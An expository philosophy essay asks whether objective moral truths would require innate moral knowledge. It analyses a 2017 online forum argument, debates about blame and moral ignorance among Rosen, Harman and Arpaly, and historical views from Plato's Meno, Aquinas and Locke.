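# Would objective morality require innate moral knowledge?

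## What "objective", "moral knowledge" and "innate" mean

Moral epistemology is the philosophical study of whether and how people can know what is right and wrong. One of its old disputes is about inborn knowledge. Some people argue that if there are objective moral truths, humans must be born knowing some of them, because nobody could have observed them, learned them from a teacher or worked them out from scratch. Others accept objective moral truths but deny that anyone is born knowing them. Someone could also hold that humans have inborn moral beliefs, all of them false. These positions are hard to compare partly because writers use "objective", "knowledge" and "innate" in several senses.

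### Objective moral truths

"Objective morality" here means that some moral claims are true, independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. This is a form of moral realism, but not all realists accept the independence claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) says realists agree that moral claims purport to report facts, as "Nyx is a black cat" does, and that some of them get the facts right. Many realists also hold that these facts are independent of human thought. Including independence in the definition rules out a simpler explanation of moral knowledge, which constructivism might provide. Constructivists hold that moral claims are true because of commitments people already have, for example as a fully rational agent would understand them. If so, people might come to know moral truths by examining their own commitments.

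Realism has two main rivals. Non-cognitivists think that moral claims express attitudes rather than report facts. Error theorists think that moral claims purport to report facts but always fail to, like claims about phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning bodies gave off.

Realists also disagree about what kind of fact a moral fact is. Naturalists think it is the kind the sciences study. One naturalist proposal is that a thing is good if it satisfies a desire that we desire to have. On this proposal, if a smoker craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't, she would get nothing good from smoking it. An evening at the piano would be good if she wants it and is glad to want it. A psychologist could in principle find out which desires we desire to have.

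Non-naturalists think that moral facts are a further kind of fact, beyond natural ones. The philosopher G. E. Moore defended this view in 1903 with what is known as the open question argument. Someone who knows that a thing is pleasant can still sensibly ask whether it is good, whereas someone who asks whether a triangle has three sides has not understood the word "triangle". Moore thought the same was true of every other natural property, and concluded that "good" does not refer to any of them. Naturalists reply that a competent speaker can also wonder whether water is H2O, and no study of the word "water" would settle it, yet water is H2O. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons answered in 1992 that the thought experiments which support this treatment of "water" give a different result for moral terms. The water example weakens Moore's argument but does not show that goodness is a natural property.

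The choice between the two forms affects how hard moral knowledge is to explain. A non-naturalist has to explain how anyone learns of facts that lie outside the sciences, which may make inborn knowledge look attractive. Naturalism does not remove the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that moral facts could be compatible with the natural facts without our being able to discover them simply by doing science. The psychologist in the example can establish that the smoker wants to want her piano practice, but needs a further reason to think that this makes the practice good.

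### Truth, knowledge and innate knowledge

Moral knowledge is true moral belief that is justified and not true by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* uses roughly this definition, justified true moral belief, and notes that a true opinion alone is not enough. A juror who tosses a coin to decide whether the death penalty is wrong may get the right answer, but does not know it. A justified belief can also be true by luck. Suppose a man asks advice from a friend whose moral judgement has always been sound. This time she has reached the wrong answer, but by a slip of the tongue she tells him the opposite, which is right. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, but he would have been wrong if she had said what she meant. Most philosophers would say that he does not know the answer.

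With this definition in hand, three claims come apart:

- There are moral truths.
- Someone knows some of them.
- Some of that knowledge is innate.

Innate knowledge is knowledge, and nobody can know what is false, so anyone who accepts the last claim has to accept the other two. But accepting an earlier claim doesn't commit a person to the later ones. Imagine an isolated society that keeps slaves, where no one, slave or free, has ever doubted that slavery is permissible. If realism is true and slavery is wrong, it is wrong there too, but no one in that society knows it. Since a moral fact of this kind holds whatever people think, it might even be one that no human being ever discovers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rationalism vs. Empiricism* (2004) allows that some moral values may lie beyond the limits of our knowledge, or even of our thought.

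A realist who can find no source of moral knowledge other than innateness can conclude either that the knowledge is inborn or that we have none. An argument from objective morality to innate knowledge therefore needs the additional premise that people know some moral truths, and its proponent has to defend that premise against the sceptic.

Moral knowledge, if it exists, does not have to be innate either. John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, rejected all innate knowledge but held that reason can reach moral truths. An error theorist can accept that children are born with a tendency to form moral beliefs, while holding that those beliefs are false.

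### Four things that could be innate

A trait is innate if a person has it or develops it without learning. Philosophers of science have long argued about whether this definition is good enough. Gross and Rey, in *Innateness*, cite a survey that discusses twenty-seven candidate definitions. One of them, from the philosopher Elliott Sober, counts a trait as innate for a given genotype if the trait emerges in all of a range of developmental environments. The range is hard to choose because hardly any trait emerges under every form of deprivation. Another definition appeals to canalization, the degree to which a trait's development is insensitive to changes in the environment. Defenders of this definition have to explain what "insensitive" means when genes and environment interact to produce practically every trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and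 Acquired Characteristics* (2009) reports a harsher criticism, that the concept of innateness confuses several properties that scientists should keep separate.

Ritchie's *What's wrong with the minimal conception of innateness in cognitive science?* defends the old view that, in psychology, "innate" means "not learned". A well-known objection imagines a pill that gives anyone who swallows it a knowledge of Latin. That knowledge isn't learned, but few would call it innate. Ritchie replies that the definition is only meant to separate what a person learns from what they start learning with, and Latin from a pill is neither. The definition is enough for the question about morality, provided that "learning" includes working something out by reason as well as observing it or hearing it from others.

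Everyone in the debate agrees that some mental equipment is innate, because children could not learn from their surroundings without it. Nativists and empiricists disagree over how much of it is specialised for particular subjects, such as language or other minds, and how much is general. Moral nativism is the view that some part of human moral judgement is both innate and specific to morality. Several quite different things could fit that description, and a single example helps to distinguish them. A four-year-old watches one child walk up to another, who has done nothing, and hit him.

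She might have an innate belief that it is wrong to hurt someone who has done nothing, even if she did not have it at birth. Khalidi observes that few nativists think infants are born with full-blown beliefs; they claim that people are disposed to form certain beliefs fairly early and with little prompting. Descartes, quoted in the philosopher Stephen Stich's *Collected Papers, Volume 1*, compared innate ideas to the gout that runs in certain families, whose infants do not suffer from gout in the womb but are born liable to contract it. It is hard to say how little prompting a belief must need to count as innate. A nursery teacher who repeats the rule every morning is teaching it, not just prompting it. The clearest sign that the belief is innate would be a child forming it in a household where nobody had ever condemned hitting.

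To count as moral knowledge, a child's innate response to hitting would also have to be a belief that hitting is wrong, not just a dislike of seeing people hurt. Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate?*, gives the example of feeling disgust when a friend has accidentally cut her finger open. You would not feel guilty or ashamed if you did the same to your own finger. On his account, the disgust therefore does not reflect a moral rule, because a moral rule involves emotions towards oneself as well as towards others. Similarly, flinching at a blow does not show that a child thinks hitting is wrong.

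A second possibility is an innate principle that she uses without being aware of it. This idea is modelled on the linguist Noam Chomsky's argument that children could not learn the grammar of their language from the speech they hear without an innate universal grammar. *Moral Nativism* (Rex and Abrantes, 2016) examines a research programme that looks for a similar universal moral grammar. On this version, the four-year-old condemns the unprovoked blow, excuses an accidental bump, and judges new cases consistently, though she could not say what the difference is. A psychologist might write the principle down as a rule about intention and provocation, but it is doubtful that the girl knows the rule. She believes her verdicts on particular cases, and she might not find the rule obvious even if someone read it to her.

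An innate bias would only make some norms easier to learn than others. Rex and Abrantes treat a predisposition to moralize behaviour with certain contents as a separate programme from moral grammar. Rex (2016) adds models in which evolved cognitive structures bias how norms arise and spread through a population. Suppose the girl learns a ban on hitting after two scoldings but would need twenty to learn a ban on eating with the left hand. Her bias is neither true nor false, so it cannot be knowledge. Its effect also depends on which norms there are to learn. A child with the same bias might grow up admiring some unprovoked harm in a community that praises raids on the neighbouring village. Such a bias could explain why many societies have similar norms even if nobody is born believing them.

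Finally, people may be born with only a capacity to learn or reason. Alfred Russel Wallace thought that an instinct for nest-building would require birds to have innate knowledge of a very definite kind. He saw no evidence for it, and credited them instead with general powers of imitation and a lower form of reason. A child with general powers like these could learn from adults' punishments that hitting is wrong, or work it out by thinking about how it would feel to be hit. Stephen Stich and Chandra Sripada have proposed a slightly more specialised mechanism, which picks up whatever norms the surrounding culture punishes people for breaking. Because it deals only with norms, a nativist may reasonably count it as support for nativism, but it has no built-in norm against harm. Hardly anyone denies that humans have innate capacities, and Locke complained that if a capacity to know something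 were enough to make the knowledge innate, everything we ever learn would count as innate.

Of the four, only the innate belief is clearly a candidate for innate moral knowledge. Even good evidence that children have a bias or a capacity does not show that they have the belief.

### What "innate" does not mean

A claim is a priori if thought alone can justify it, without evidence from experience. Many philosophers of earlier centuries tied innate ideas to a priori knowledge, but Gross and Rey note that most recent writers do not. "Innate" describes where a belief came from, while "a priori" describes what supports it.

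A priori knowledge need not be innate. Nobody is born knowing Euclid's theorem that there is no largest prime number, but it can be proved without observation or experiment. If there were a largest prime, we could multiply all the primes together and add one. Dividing the result by any prime would leave a remainder of one, but every whole number above one has a prime divisor, so there can be no largest prime. An innate belief also need not be a priori knowledge, because it could be false, and nobody can know a falsehood. Gross and Rey give the example of the belief that space is Euclidean, which could be innate and false. (In Euclidean space the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees; in physical space, according to general relativity, they need not.)

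Universal beliefs need not be innate either. Practically everyone believes that they have a nose, but they learn this by touching it or seeing it in a mirror. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral epistemology cites considerable evidence that people everywhere espouse a few core values, including avoiding harm to others. Children could learn this value too, because every society contains people who dislike being hurt and complain about it. Conversely, an innate trait need not be universal. A liability to gout, for example, can be innate in some families and absent from the rest.

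Similarly, how early a trait appears is a poor guide to whether it is innate. Adult sexual characteristics are innate but take more than a decade to develop. *Congenital belief*, a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, points out that "congenital" means only "present at birth", and that a fetus has a working nervous system for some time before birth. A newborn could already have learned something in the womb, such as the sound of its mother's voice.

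A claim is self-evident if understanding it is enough to justify believing it. The claim that every widow has been married is self-evident, but a child has to learn what marriage is before she can understand or believe it. Even if people innately believe that space is Euclidean, that belief is not self-evident.

### Why an innate true belief may fall short of knowledge

Suppose that realism is true, that unprovoked harm is wrong, and that a child is born disposed to believe so. She has a true belief that she did not learn, but whether it is knowledge depends on what justifies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rationalism and empiricism raises this problem for defenders of innate knowledge. An experience may trigger the belief, but by their own account the experience does not support it, and neither does reasoning. If the disposition came from a random mutation that could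 as easily have produced the belief that harming strangers is admirable, the child would be right by luck, like the juror with the coin.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers explains how an innate belief could count as knowledge by using reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. On this view, an innate belief is knowledge if the process that made it innate is reliable. Carruthers applies this to everyday psychology, for example the belief that injury tends to cause pain, and argues that natural selection is a reliable source of such beliefs. However, reliabilism is controversial, and it makes innate knowledge hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge, since in both cases an experience triggers a reliable process that ends in a belief. The reliability of selection also has to be shown separately for each subject. An animal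 that is wrong about what causes pain will tend to get hurt, so there is some reason to expect selection to favour true beliefs about pain. Evolutionary arguments against moral knowledge dispute whether anything similar holds for beliefs about right and wrong.

Whether an unreliable process leaves a moral judgement unjustified depends on the theory of justification. According to *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, externalists hold that unreliability alone may leave the judgement unjustified, while internalists can allow that it is justified as long as the person is unaware of the problem. On the internalist view, the child with the lucky mutation may be justified until somebody tells her about it.

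She would then have an undercutting defeater, which is information that removes the support for a belief without showing the belief to be false. In the standard example, you see a table that looks red, then learn that a red lamp is shining on it. You lose your reason for thinking the table is red, though it may still be red. Learning of the mutation would likewise remove her reason for thinking unprovoked harm is wrong, while leaving open whether it is. She might find other support for the belief, such as an argument that does not rely on her inborn conviction. If the argument is good, she may come to know that unprovoked harm is wrong, but this knowledge would not be innate because it would depend on the argument.

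## The argument that objective morality requires innate knowledge

Anyone who argues that objective morality requires innate knowledge has to show that people know some moral truths they could not have learned. A user of The Philosophy Forum, an online discussion site, tried to do this in a few lines on 4 November 2017. The post drew 168 comments, and the user revised the argument while answering them. The argument is informal, but it rests on two ideas that many people find plausible: that nobody deserves blame for breaking a rule they could not have known, and that a chain of teachers must start with someone who was not taught.

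### The argument of 2017

*If objective morality exists, then its knowledge must be innate* (2017), by a user who posts as A Christian Philosophy, opens with a joke. A priest teaches a peasant about God. The peasant asks whether he would have gone to hell if he had not known about God and had not worshipped. Not if he honestly did not know, says the priest. "Then why did you tell me?!" asks the peasant. (Another user traced the joke to the American writer Annie Dillard.)

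The author thinks the priest is right, because a just God would judge the peasant by his intentions. If the peasant cares only about saving himself, he was already selfish before the priest arrived. In another of the author's examples, a driver who hits a man who deliberately jumped in front of the car has done nothing morally bad, and deserves no praise if the man turns out to be a terrorist. Courts also punish attempted murder more severely than accidental killing, although only the accident leaves someone dead.

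The argument then runs as follows:

1. Morality requires good or evil intentions.
2. Nobody can intend good or evil without knowing what good and evil are.
3. So morality requires knowledge of good and evil.
4. It is absurd to suppose that this knowledge was taught. Who was the first teacher, and why would he tell us?
5. So if objective morality exists, knowledge of it must be innate.

Step 4 raises the peasant's question again. If ignorant people are innocent, why teach them right from wrong, when doing so seems only to expose them to blame? One possible reason is to protect other people. A doctor who warns a colleague that a common drug harms unborn children makes him culpable if he keeps prescribing it, but she also protects his patients. The joke works because the peasant's ignorance puts nobody else at risk.

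In the comments on 2 December, a user called Hanover asked why people can't learn that killing is wrong in the way they learn that there are rocks. The author replied that experience gives people no test for telling right from wrong. Harm is not enough, the author argued, because some harm is justified. If someone cuts off an attacker's arm in self-defence, witnesses see the same wound and hear the same screams as they would if the cutting were a crime. A few days later the author adopted a point from the philosopher David Hume, which another user had raised, that statements about what is the case do not entail statements about what ought to be. The author concluded that nobody can learn morality by observation, and proposed that conscience supplies the "raw sense data" instead.

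In January 2018, A Christian Philosophy also limited the claim to a few first principles, such as "do good and avoid evil" and the equal value of all humans. People deduce the Golden Rule from these, and then more detailed rules against killing, stealing and lying, which can vary with the situation. This makes the position easier to defend, since disagreement about detailed rules no longer counts against it. But "do good and avoid evil" doesn't specify which things are good, while the equal value of all humans is a substantial claim that many societies have denied.

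### Why the conclusion does not follow

The original argument is invalid because its conclusion could be false even if all its premises were true. Even if nobody could have been taught moral truths, people might have observed them or worked them out. In later comments, the author tries to rule out observation but not reasoning, and relies on reasoning to get from the first principles to the Golden Rule. If people can reason their way that far, the author needs to explain why they cannot reason their way to the principles too.

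The word "morality" in steps 1 and 3 is also a problem. The examples of the driver and the courts are about whether a person deserves praise or blame, and they don't show that moral truths depend on anyone's knowledge or intentions. In the isolated society that keeps slaves without questioning it, slavery can be wrong even if nobody there is to blame for it. A realist could add, without contradiction, that no one has ever deserved blame.

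Objectivity does matter to step 4. If people had invented morality, the first teacher would have been its inventor, and would have known its rules the way the inventor of a game does. But if morality is objective, someone has to discover a moral truth before anyone can teach it.

### A repaired argument

A better version replaces the claim about intentions with one about who is bound by moral requirements, and lists the other sources of knowledge:

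1. If there are objective moral requirements, they bind every competent person.
2. A requirement binds a person only if she can know about it.
3. People can know about moral requirements only by being taught them, observing them, working them out or being born with the knowledge.
4. Nobody can get this knowledge from teaching, observation or reasoning.
5. So if there are objective moral requirements, every competent person is born with knowledge of them.

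"Competent" excludes infants and anyone else who cannot guide their actions by reasons. Most realists would accept the first premise for at least some requirements. They think, for example, that a ban on torture applies even to people who have never heard of it.

The second premise appeals to fairness, but it is easy to confuse with the principle that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. A slaveholder who has never heard anyone criticise slavery is able to free his slaves, even though he doesn't know that he should. To reach the second premise, its defender must add that the slaveholder also needs to be able to free them for a good reason and not by accident. The philosopher Neil Levy holds something close to this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), he thinks that people deserve blame only if they could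 have met the relevant standard rationally, by thinking about the reasons they take themselves to have.

Levy's claim is about blame, however, and an act can be wrong without being blameworthy. In the encyclopedia entry's example, John presses a button on the wall of a gym, thinking it is a light switch. It starts the treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. If someone rewired the button overnight and John had no way of finding out, it is natural to say that he did something wrong but is not to blame. Some philosophers would deny that it was wrong, because they think that what a person ought to do depends on her evidence. Anyone who disagrees with them should reject the second premise or restate it as a claim about blame. The restated argument also needs a further premise, that people actually deserve blame for what they do.

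Even if the second premise is true, it requires only that people can know a moral requirement, not that they do. A driver in a foreign country has to keep to the speed limit because he can look it up, whether or not he has done so. In the same way, moral requirements might bind people who are born only with an ability to learn about them. Changing the premise to "does know" would let people escape a requirement by never thinking about it. The first two premises therefore support an innate ability at most, and Locke would have accepted an innate ability to reason. The argument for innate knowledge depends on the fourth premise. If there is no way to learn or work out moral truths, the innate ability can't be a general one, and moral beliefs must develop without learning or reasoning.

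The list of sources in the third premise may also be incomplete. People are born with eyes that can tell red from green, but nobody is born knowing that a particular apple is red. A child might similarly be born with a conscience that makes unprovoked hitting seem wrong when she sees it. Her conscience would be innate, but what she learned by using it would not be. A Christian Philosophy compares conscience to the senses, which fits an innate ability of this kind better than innate knowledge. If A Christian Philosophy counts using conscience as a kind of observation, the fourth premise is false.

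It is also doubtful how much every competent person can know about morality. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman points out in *Ethics is Hard! What Follows?* (2019) that it is hard to know what we owe to strangers or animals, and that thoughtful people who are trying to live morally get such things wrong. If a requirement binds only people who can know about it, some of the harder requirements may not bind everyone. The forum author could reply that the innate principles are simple but hard to apply. But then people need more than innate knowledge to find out what they should do.

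### Whether blame requires moral knowledge

On the first day, a user called creativesoul objected to the claim that people cannot intend evil without knowing what evil is. Creativesoul said that an intention can be evil even if the person who has it does not realise this. The author replied by asking how anyone could intend to draw a quasar without knowing what a quasar is.

The answer depends on how we describe the intention. A child who copies a photograph of a quasar intends to draw the bright thing in the picture, which is a quasar, but she doesn't intend to draw it *as* a quasar. Philosophers make the same distinction about wrongdoing. A person has *de re* awareness of what makes an act wrong if he is aware of the features that make it wrong, such as that it will injure Mary, and *de dicto* awareness if he is aware that it is wrong. The encyclopedia entry on responsibility describes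 a second John, who grew up in a very sexist society and starts the treadmill to hurt Mary. He knows what he is doing to her but doesn't believe it is wrong. His intention seems evil, even though he doesn't intend the act as evil. The forum argument shows that he would need moral knowledge to intend the act as evil, but not that he needs it to have an evil intention.

The post's appeal to the courts is not much help here, because they usually consider whether the accused meant to cause the harm, and often convict people who did not know they were breaking the law. *Ignorance as a Moral Excuse* notes that this can seem unduly harsh, so legal practice may not be a good guide to who deserves blame.

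Even philosophers who think that blame requires *de dicto* awareness usually ask for belief, not knowledge. Gideon Rosen describes a man called Dorfman who poisons his wife's tea with arsenic bought from a chemist. The chemist is a notorious liar who usually sells sugar to would-be poisoners, so Dorfman has no good reason to trust him. Dorfman correctly believes that the powder is arsenic but does not know it, and he is no less to blame for that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* reports a similar argument that a person who believes her act is wrong has no excuse merely because her belief falls short of knowledge. This is a serious problem for the forum argument. If blame requires only belief, then widespread blame would show only that people have moral beliefs, and an innate moral belief need not be knowledge.

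Some philosophers think people deserve blame whenever they do what they believe to be wrong, even if the belief is false. In Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery. He believes this is wrong because it robs Jim's owner, and he expects to go to hell for it. On the view above, Huck deserves blame for doing something good. Nomy Arpaly's account of moral responsibility is more attractive. She holds that an act is blameworthy if it comes from caring too little about what in fact matters morally. Huck cares about Jim, who matters morally whatever Huck believes about property, so on her account he isn't blameworthy for helping him. The story also raises a problem for the idea that conscience supplies innate moral data, because what Huck calls his conscience is a belief that he should give Jim up, which he learned from the adults around him.

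Rosen and Michael Zimmerman have argued that moral ignorance excuses people much more often than we think. Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, sets out Rosen's reasoning with the case of Anne, who spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee believing it is sugar. She is to blame for poisoning him only if her mistake is her fault, and it can be her fault only because of something she did earlier, such as not reading the label. If she did not realise that she ought to read it, she is to blame for not reading it only if she is to blame for not realising that, and so on. Rosen thinks the chain can end only in akrasia, where Anne did something while believing that she should not do it.

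Rosen applies the same reasoning to moral ignorance. He considers an ancient slaveholder whose slaves are prisoners of war. The slaveholder does not think they are inferior to him, and he can see that being a slave is awful, so he is not mistaken about the non-moral facts. He thinks about morality as much as anyone else does, and nobody has ever suggested to him that slavery is wrong. Rosen concludes that the slaveholder is not to blame for keeping slaves.

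Harman disagrees. She first argues, drawing on Alexander Guerrero, that ignorance alone does not excuse anyone. If Alice thinks there is an even chance that a white powder is cyanide and puts it in Bob's coffee anyway, she is to blame for poisoning him. At most, a false belief that the act is permissible might excuse a person. Harman then describes people who have such beliefs but whom most of us would still blame. One is a father in the 1950s who saves to send his sons to college but not his daughter. Another is a businessman who discusses his ruthless methods at length with a critical brother and decides they are good for the economy.

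A common response is that such people must have been careless or self-serving in forming their beliefs. Michele Moody-Adams points out that people who benefit from a practice often do not want to find out that it is wrong. William FitzPatrick blames a ruthless businessman for vices such as arrogance and incuriosity. Harman accepts that this is true of many wrongdoers but thinks others have reflected responsibly and still reached the wrong answer. She thinks they are still to blame, because people have a moral obligation to believe the moral truths relevant to their actions. Using Arpaly's account, she suggests that the father's false belief, like his treatment of his daughter, shows that he cares too little about something that matters.

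According to the encyclopedia entry, most philosophers find Rosen and Zimmerman's conclusion hard to believe because it would excuse most ordinary wrongdoers. Harman, in turn, has to explain how the slaveholder could be to blame if his belief was a reasonable response to his evidence. She claims that people who know the non-moral facts often have enough evidence that they are acting wrongly, but she says that she does not defend this claim in the paper. If it is false, she would still blame the slaveholder and call him morally unlucky.

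Neither side supports the argument for innate knowledge. If Harman and Arpaly are right, people can deserve blame without knowing that they have done wrong. If Rosen and Zimmerman are right, blame requires moral awareness, but many people lack it and are not to blame. The argument would have to combine Rosen's principle about blame with Harman's judgement that the slaveholder is to blame. Together, these would imply that the slaveholder was aware, at some level, that slavery is wrong.

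The forum author comes close to saying this. In one comment the author agrees that "unjust people know they are unjust", and in another says that a person who sincerely did not know would have made an honest mistake. A user called Sam26 objected that this is circular, since the only reason to think that all unjust people know they are unjust is the theory of innate knowledge. The author could appeal to self-deception instead. The encyclopedia entry describes Susan, whose libertarian friends persuade her that she need not pay her taxes. She wants to fit in with them, but deep down she still believes that not paying is wrong. Some slaveholders may have been like Susan, but the argument works only if all of them were, including those who never heard anyone criticize slavery. Besides, Susan could have learned at school that people ought to pay their taxes, so a belief that someone hides from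 herself need not be innate.

### The first teacher

The forum author originally used a regress argument to rule out teaching. If I learned from my parents that cruelty is wrong, they may have learned it from theirs, and so on. Human history is finite, so someone must have known it first without being taught.

That person could have discovered it, just as whoever first proved Euclid's theorem about primes did so without being taught it. The user BlueBanana made this point with a parody: nobody can have been taught anything, because who was the first teacher? The author replied that people can observe most things and then teach them to others, but nobody can observe morality. On the author's view, we observe acts and must already know some morality to judge them. The regress argument therefore depends on the claim that moral truths cannot be discovered, which needs its own defence.

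Even if the first teacher had innate moral knowledge, the regress would not show that everyone does. One person born knowing that cruelty is wrong could have taught it to everyone else. A Christian could also answer that God was the first teacher. The author says in the thread that goodness is part of God's essence, and such a God would not need to learn about it from anyone. Another user mentioned indigenous peoples who believe their laws came from deities and teach these laws to their children because they assume the children do not know them.

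Morality may have had no first teacher. A user called bioazer compared it to language, which children pick up from those around them although nobody invented it. The comparison explains how a moral code could develop gradually, but not how anyone could know that the code is correct. According to a realist, a whole society can be wrong about slavery, whereas English speakers cannot all be wrong about what "dog" means in English, because their use of the word gives it its meaning.

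The user gurugeorge, who thinks that morality is partly objective, offered a theory that might fill this gap. Societies try out different rules, the more successful societies survive, and their children absorb the rules. If moral truths are truths about what helps people to flourish, this process could bring a society's rules closer to those truths without any one person discovering them. But a society can last for centuries by treating some of its members terribly. Slavery made many societies richer, but that doesn't make it right. Someone still has to be able to tell which surviving rules are correct. Anyone who could do that by observation or reasoning could also have been the first teacher. If nobody could, and nobody was born with the knowledge, parents have been passing on moral beliefs that none of them knew to be true.

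## Plato, Locke and Leibniz on inborn moral principles

The dispute over inborn moral knowledge goes back at least to Plato's *Meno*, a dialogue from about 380 BC. Meno, a young aristocrat from Thessaly, asks Socrates whether people become virtuous through teaching, practice, nature or something else. Socrates replies that he can't say how people get virtue because he doesn't know what it is.

### The slave boy and the square

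Meno offers several definitions of virtue and has to give up each one. He then asks how Socrates can look for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates turns this into a dilemma, usually known as the paradox of inquiry. You have no need to look for something you already know, and if you don't know it, you don't know what to look for. If the dilemma is sound, nobody can discover a moral truth or any other.

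Socrates answers with a doctrine he says he heard from priests and priestesses. The soul is immortal and learned everything, including what virtue is, in its many earlier lives, so what we call learning is recollection. To convince Meno, he questions a slave boy who grew up in Meno's house and has never had a geometry lesson.

Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet and an area of four square feet, and asks the boy how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, but then sees by counting that this square would have an area of sixteen square feet, four times the original. The answer must lie between two and four feet, so he tries three, which gives an area of nine. Then he admits that he doesn't know.

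Socrates now puts four of the original squares together to make the square of sixteen, and draws a diagonal across each, so that the four diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts a square of four in half. The tilted square contains four of these halves, each with an area of two, so its area is eight. The side of the double square is therefore the diagonal of the original. (Its length is 2√2 feet, or about 2.83, and no fraction gives it exactly, so the boy could not have found it by trying more numbers.)

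Socrates concludes that the boy found the answer in himself. Since nobody taught it to him in this life, he argues, the boy's soul must always have had it.

The scene is poor evidence that the boy already knew the theorem, because Socrates draws the diagonals and for much of the conversation the boy only has to say yes. But the boy doesn't just take Socrates's word for it. He gives up his first two answers because he can see that they produce squares with areas of sixteen and nine. This is good evidence that someone with no training can follow a proof, which requires an innate capacity to reason. An earlier life wouldn't explain much anyway, because we would still have to ask how the soul learned geometry then.

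The boy does show what is wrong with the paradox of inquiry. He knew that the square he was looking for had an area of eight, which was enough to reject wrong answers before he had the right one. Meno does something similar when he defines virtue as the power to get good things such as gold and silver, then drops the definition when he sees that it would include getting them dishonestly. But people had been talking to Meno about justice all his life, so his ability to spot a bad definition is no evidence that he was born with moral knowledge. He also can't check his answer by counting squares, as the boy can, and has only his conviction that dishonest gain is not virtue.

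Socrates says he is not altogether confident of the doctrine. He is sure only that people will be better and braver if they believe they ought to inquire.

The rest of the dialogue is about whether virtue can be taught. The politician Anytus says that any Athenian gentleman could teach it, and that the gentlemen learned it from the generation before. This is the chain of teachers that the forum author traced back to a first teacher. Socrates doubts that such a chain exists. The statesman Themistocles had his son Cleophantus taught to throw a javelin while standing upright on a horse, but nobody called Cleophantus wise or good. Socrates says that if virtue could be taught, Themistocles would have had his son taught that too. The example is little evidence about moral knowledge, because Cleophantus may have known what his father thought was right and not done it.

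Socrates also rejects the idea that people are good by nature. If they were, he says, experts would have picked out the good children, and the city would have guarded them in the citadel more carefully than its gold. He ends by suggesting that virtue is "an instinct given by God to the virtuous", though he adds that no one can be certain of this without knowing what virtue is. On this view, good statesmen have true opinions without knowledge. A man with a true opinion about the road to Larisa is as good a guide as one who has travelled it. But his opinion is less secure until he ties it down by working out the reason for it, which Socrates says is what he meant by recollection.

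Plato's *Meno* is famous for defending inborn knowledge, but it ends with Socrates and Meno agreeing that nature gives people neither knowledge nor true opinion. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the boy had true opinions in him all along. Perhaps Plato means that such opinions are useless until someone awakens them. Even after they are awakened, Socrates says, the boy will know the theorem only after much more questioning. If people have inborn moral opinions, those too would need reasons before they became knowledge.

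### The law written on the heart

People need some access to the moral law to deserve blame for breaking it, so a gift that God gives only to the virtuous cannot explain why everyone else is blameworthy. In his letter to the Romans (2:14–15), the apostle Paul writes that when Gentiles, who do not have the law of Moses, do by nature what it requires, they show that its requirements are written on their hearts, and that their conscience also bears witness. This supports his argument that God will judge Jews and Gentiles alike, because it means the Gentiles cannot plead ignorance. Paul does not explain how the requirements came to be written there, so a reader could take him to mean that people are born with this knowledge or that they reach it by thinking.

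Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, held that everyone has synderesis, a natural and lasting grasp of the first principles of action. The most basic is that we should do good and avoid evil, which is also one of the forum author's principles. Conscience applies these principles to particular acts. Aquinas thought that synderesis never errs but that conscience can, when someone combines a true principle with a false belief. For example, a heretic who wrongly believes that God forbids all oaths may think he should die rather than swear one.

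This makes everyone answerable for something while allowing for a great deal of honest error. Aquinas compared the mind at birth to a blank tablet, and thought that people accept the first principles as soon as they understand the terms, which they can do only after some experience. On his account, the inborn part is closer to a capacity than to a belief, so this is not quite a theory of innate knowledge.

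### Locke's case against innate moral rules

In *Neither Principles nor Ideas Are Innate*, the first book of his *Essay* (1690), John Locke attacks the view that the soul comes into the world with certain principles already stamped on it. He says that showing how people can get all their knowledge by using their natural faculties would be enough to refute this view. Strictly, it would not, since someone might be born with knowledge he could also have acquired, but it would leave no reason to suppose that he was.

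Defenders of innate principles often appealed to universal agreement. Locke replies in *An essay concerning human understanding* that no moral rule is universally accepted. The best candidates are justice and the keeping of contracts, which even thieves observe among themselves. But a highwayman who shares the loot fairly with his gang and then robs the next honest man he meets doesn't accept justice as a principle. He shares fairly because the gang would otherwise fall apart. Someone might object that he accepts justice in his thoughts while breaking it in practice. Locke answers that people's actions are the best guide to their thoughts, and that an innate practical principle ought to affect what people do. He allows that the desire for happiness and the aversion to misery are innate and constantly influence everyone, but these are appetites rather than knowledge.

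Locke also argues that people break moral rules without remorse, as when an army sacks a town. He adds a long list of cruel customs, many of them from travellers' reports that he could not check. His best example comes from more familiar peoples, the Greeks and Romans, who left unwanted infants outdoors to die. He says that nobody condemned this, yet he thinks that if any moral rule is innate, it is that parents should look after their children.

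Locke acknowledges that people can break a rule they know. He accepts this explanation where the offenders show some shame or fear of punishment, but he does not believe that a whole society could openly approve of something that each member knew for certain to be wrong. This is a strong argument against innate knowledge that is clear and certain to everyone who has it, but a weaker one against an innate tendency that poverty or custom can override. A Roman father who exposed a child he could not feed may have felt that he should protect the child and acted against that feeling.

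Locke argues that conscience doesn't support the case for innate moral principles, because it is only a person's own opinion about whether his actions are right. Some people's consciences urge them to do what other people's forbid, so if conscience were a sign of innate principles, contradictory principles could be innate. Twain's Huck Finn would be a good example, since his conscience tells him to turn in Jim, who has escaped slavery.

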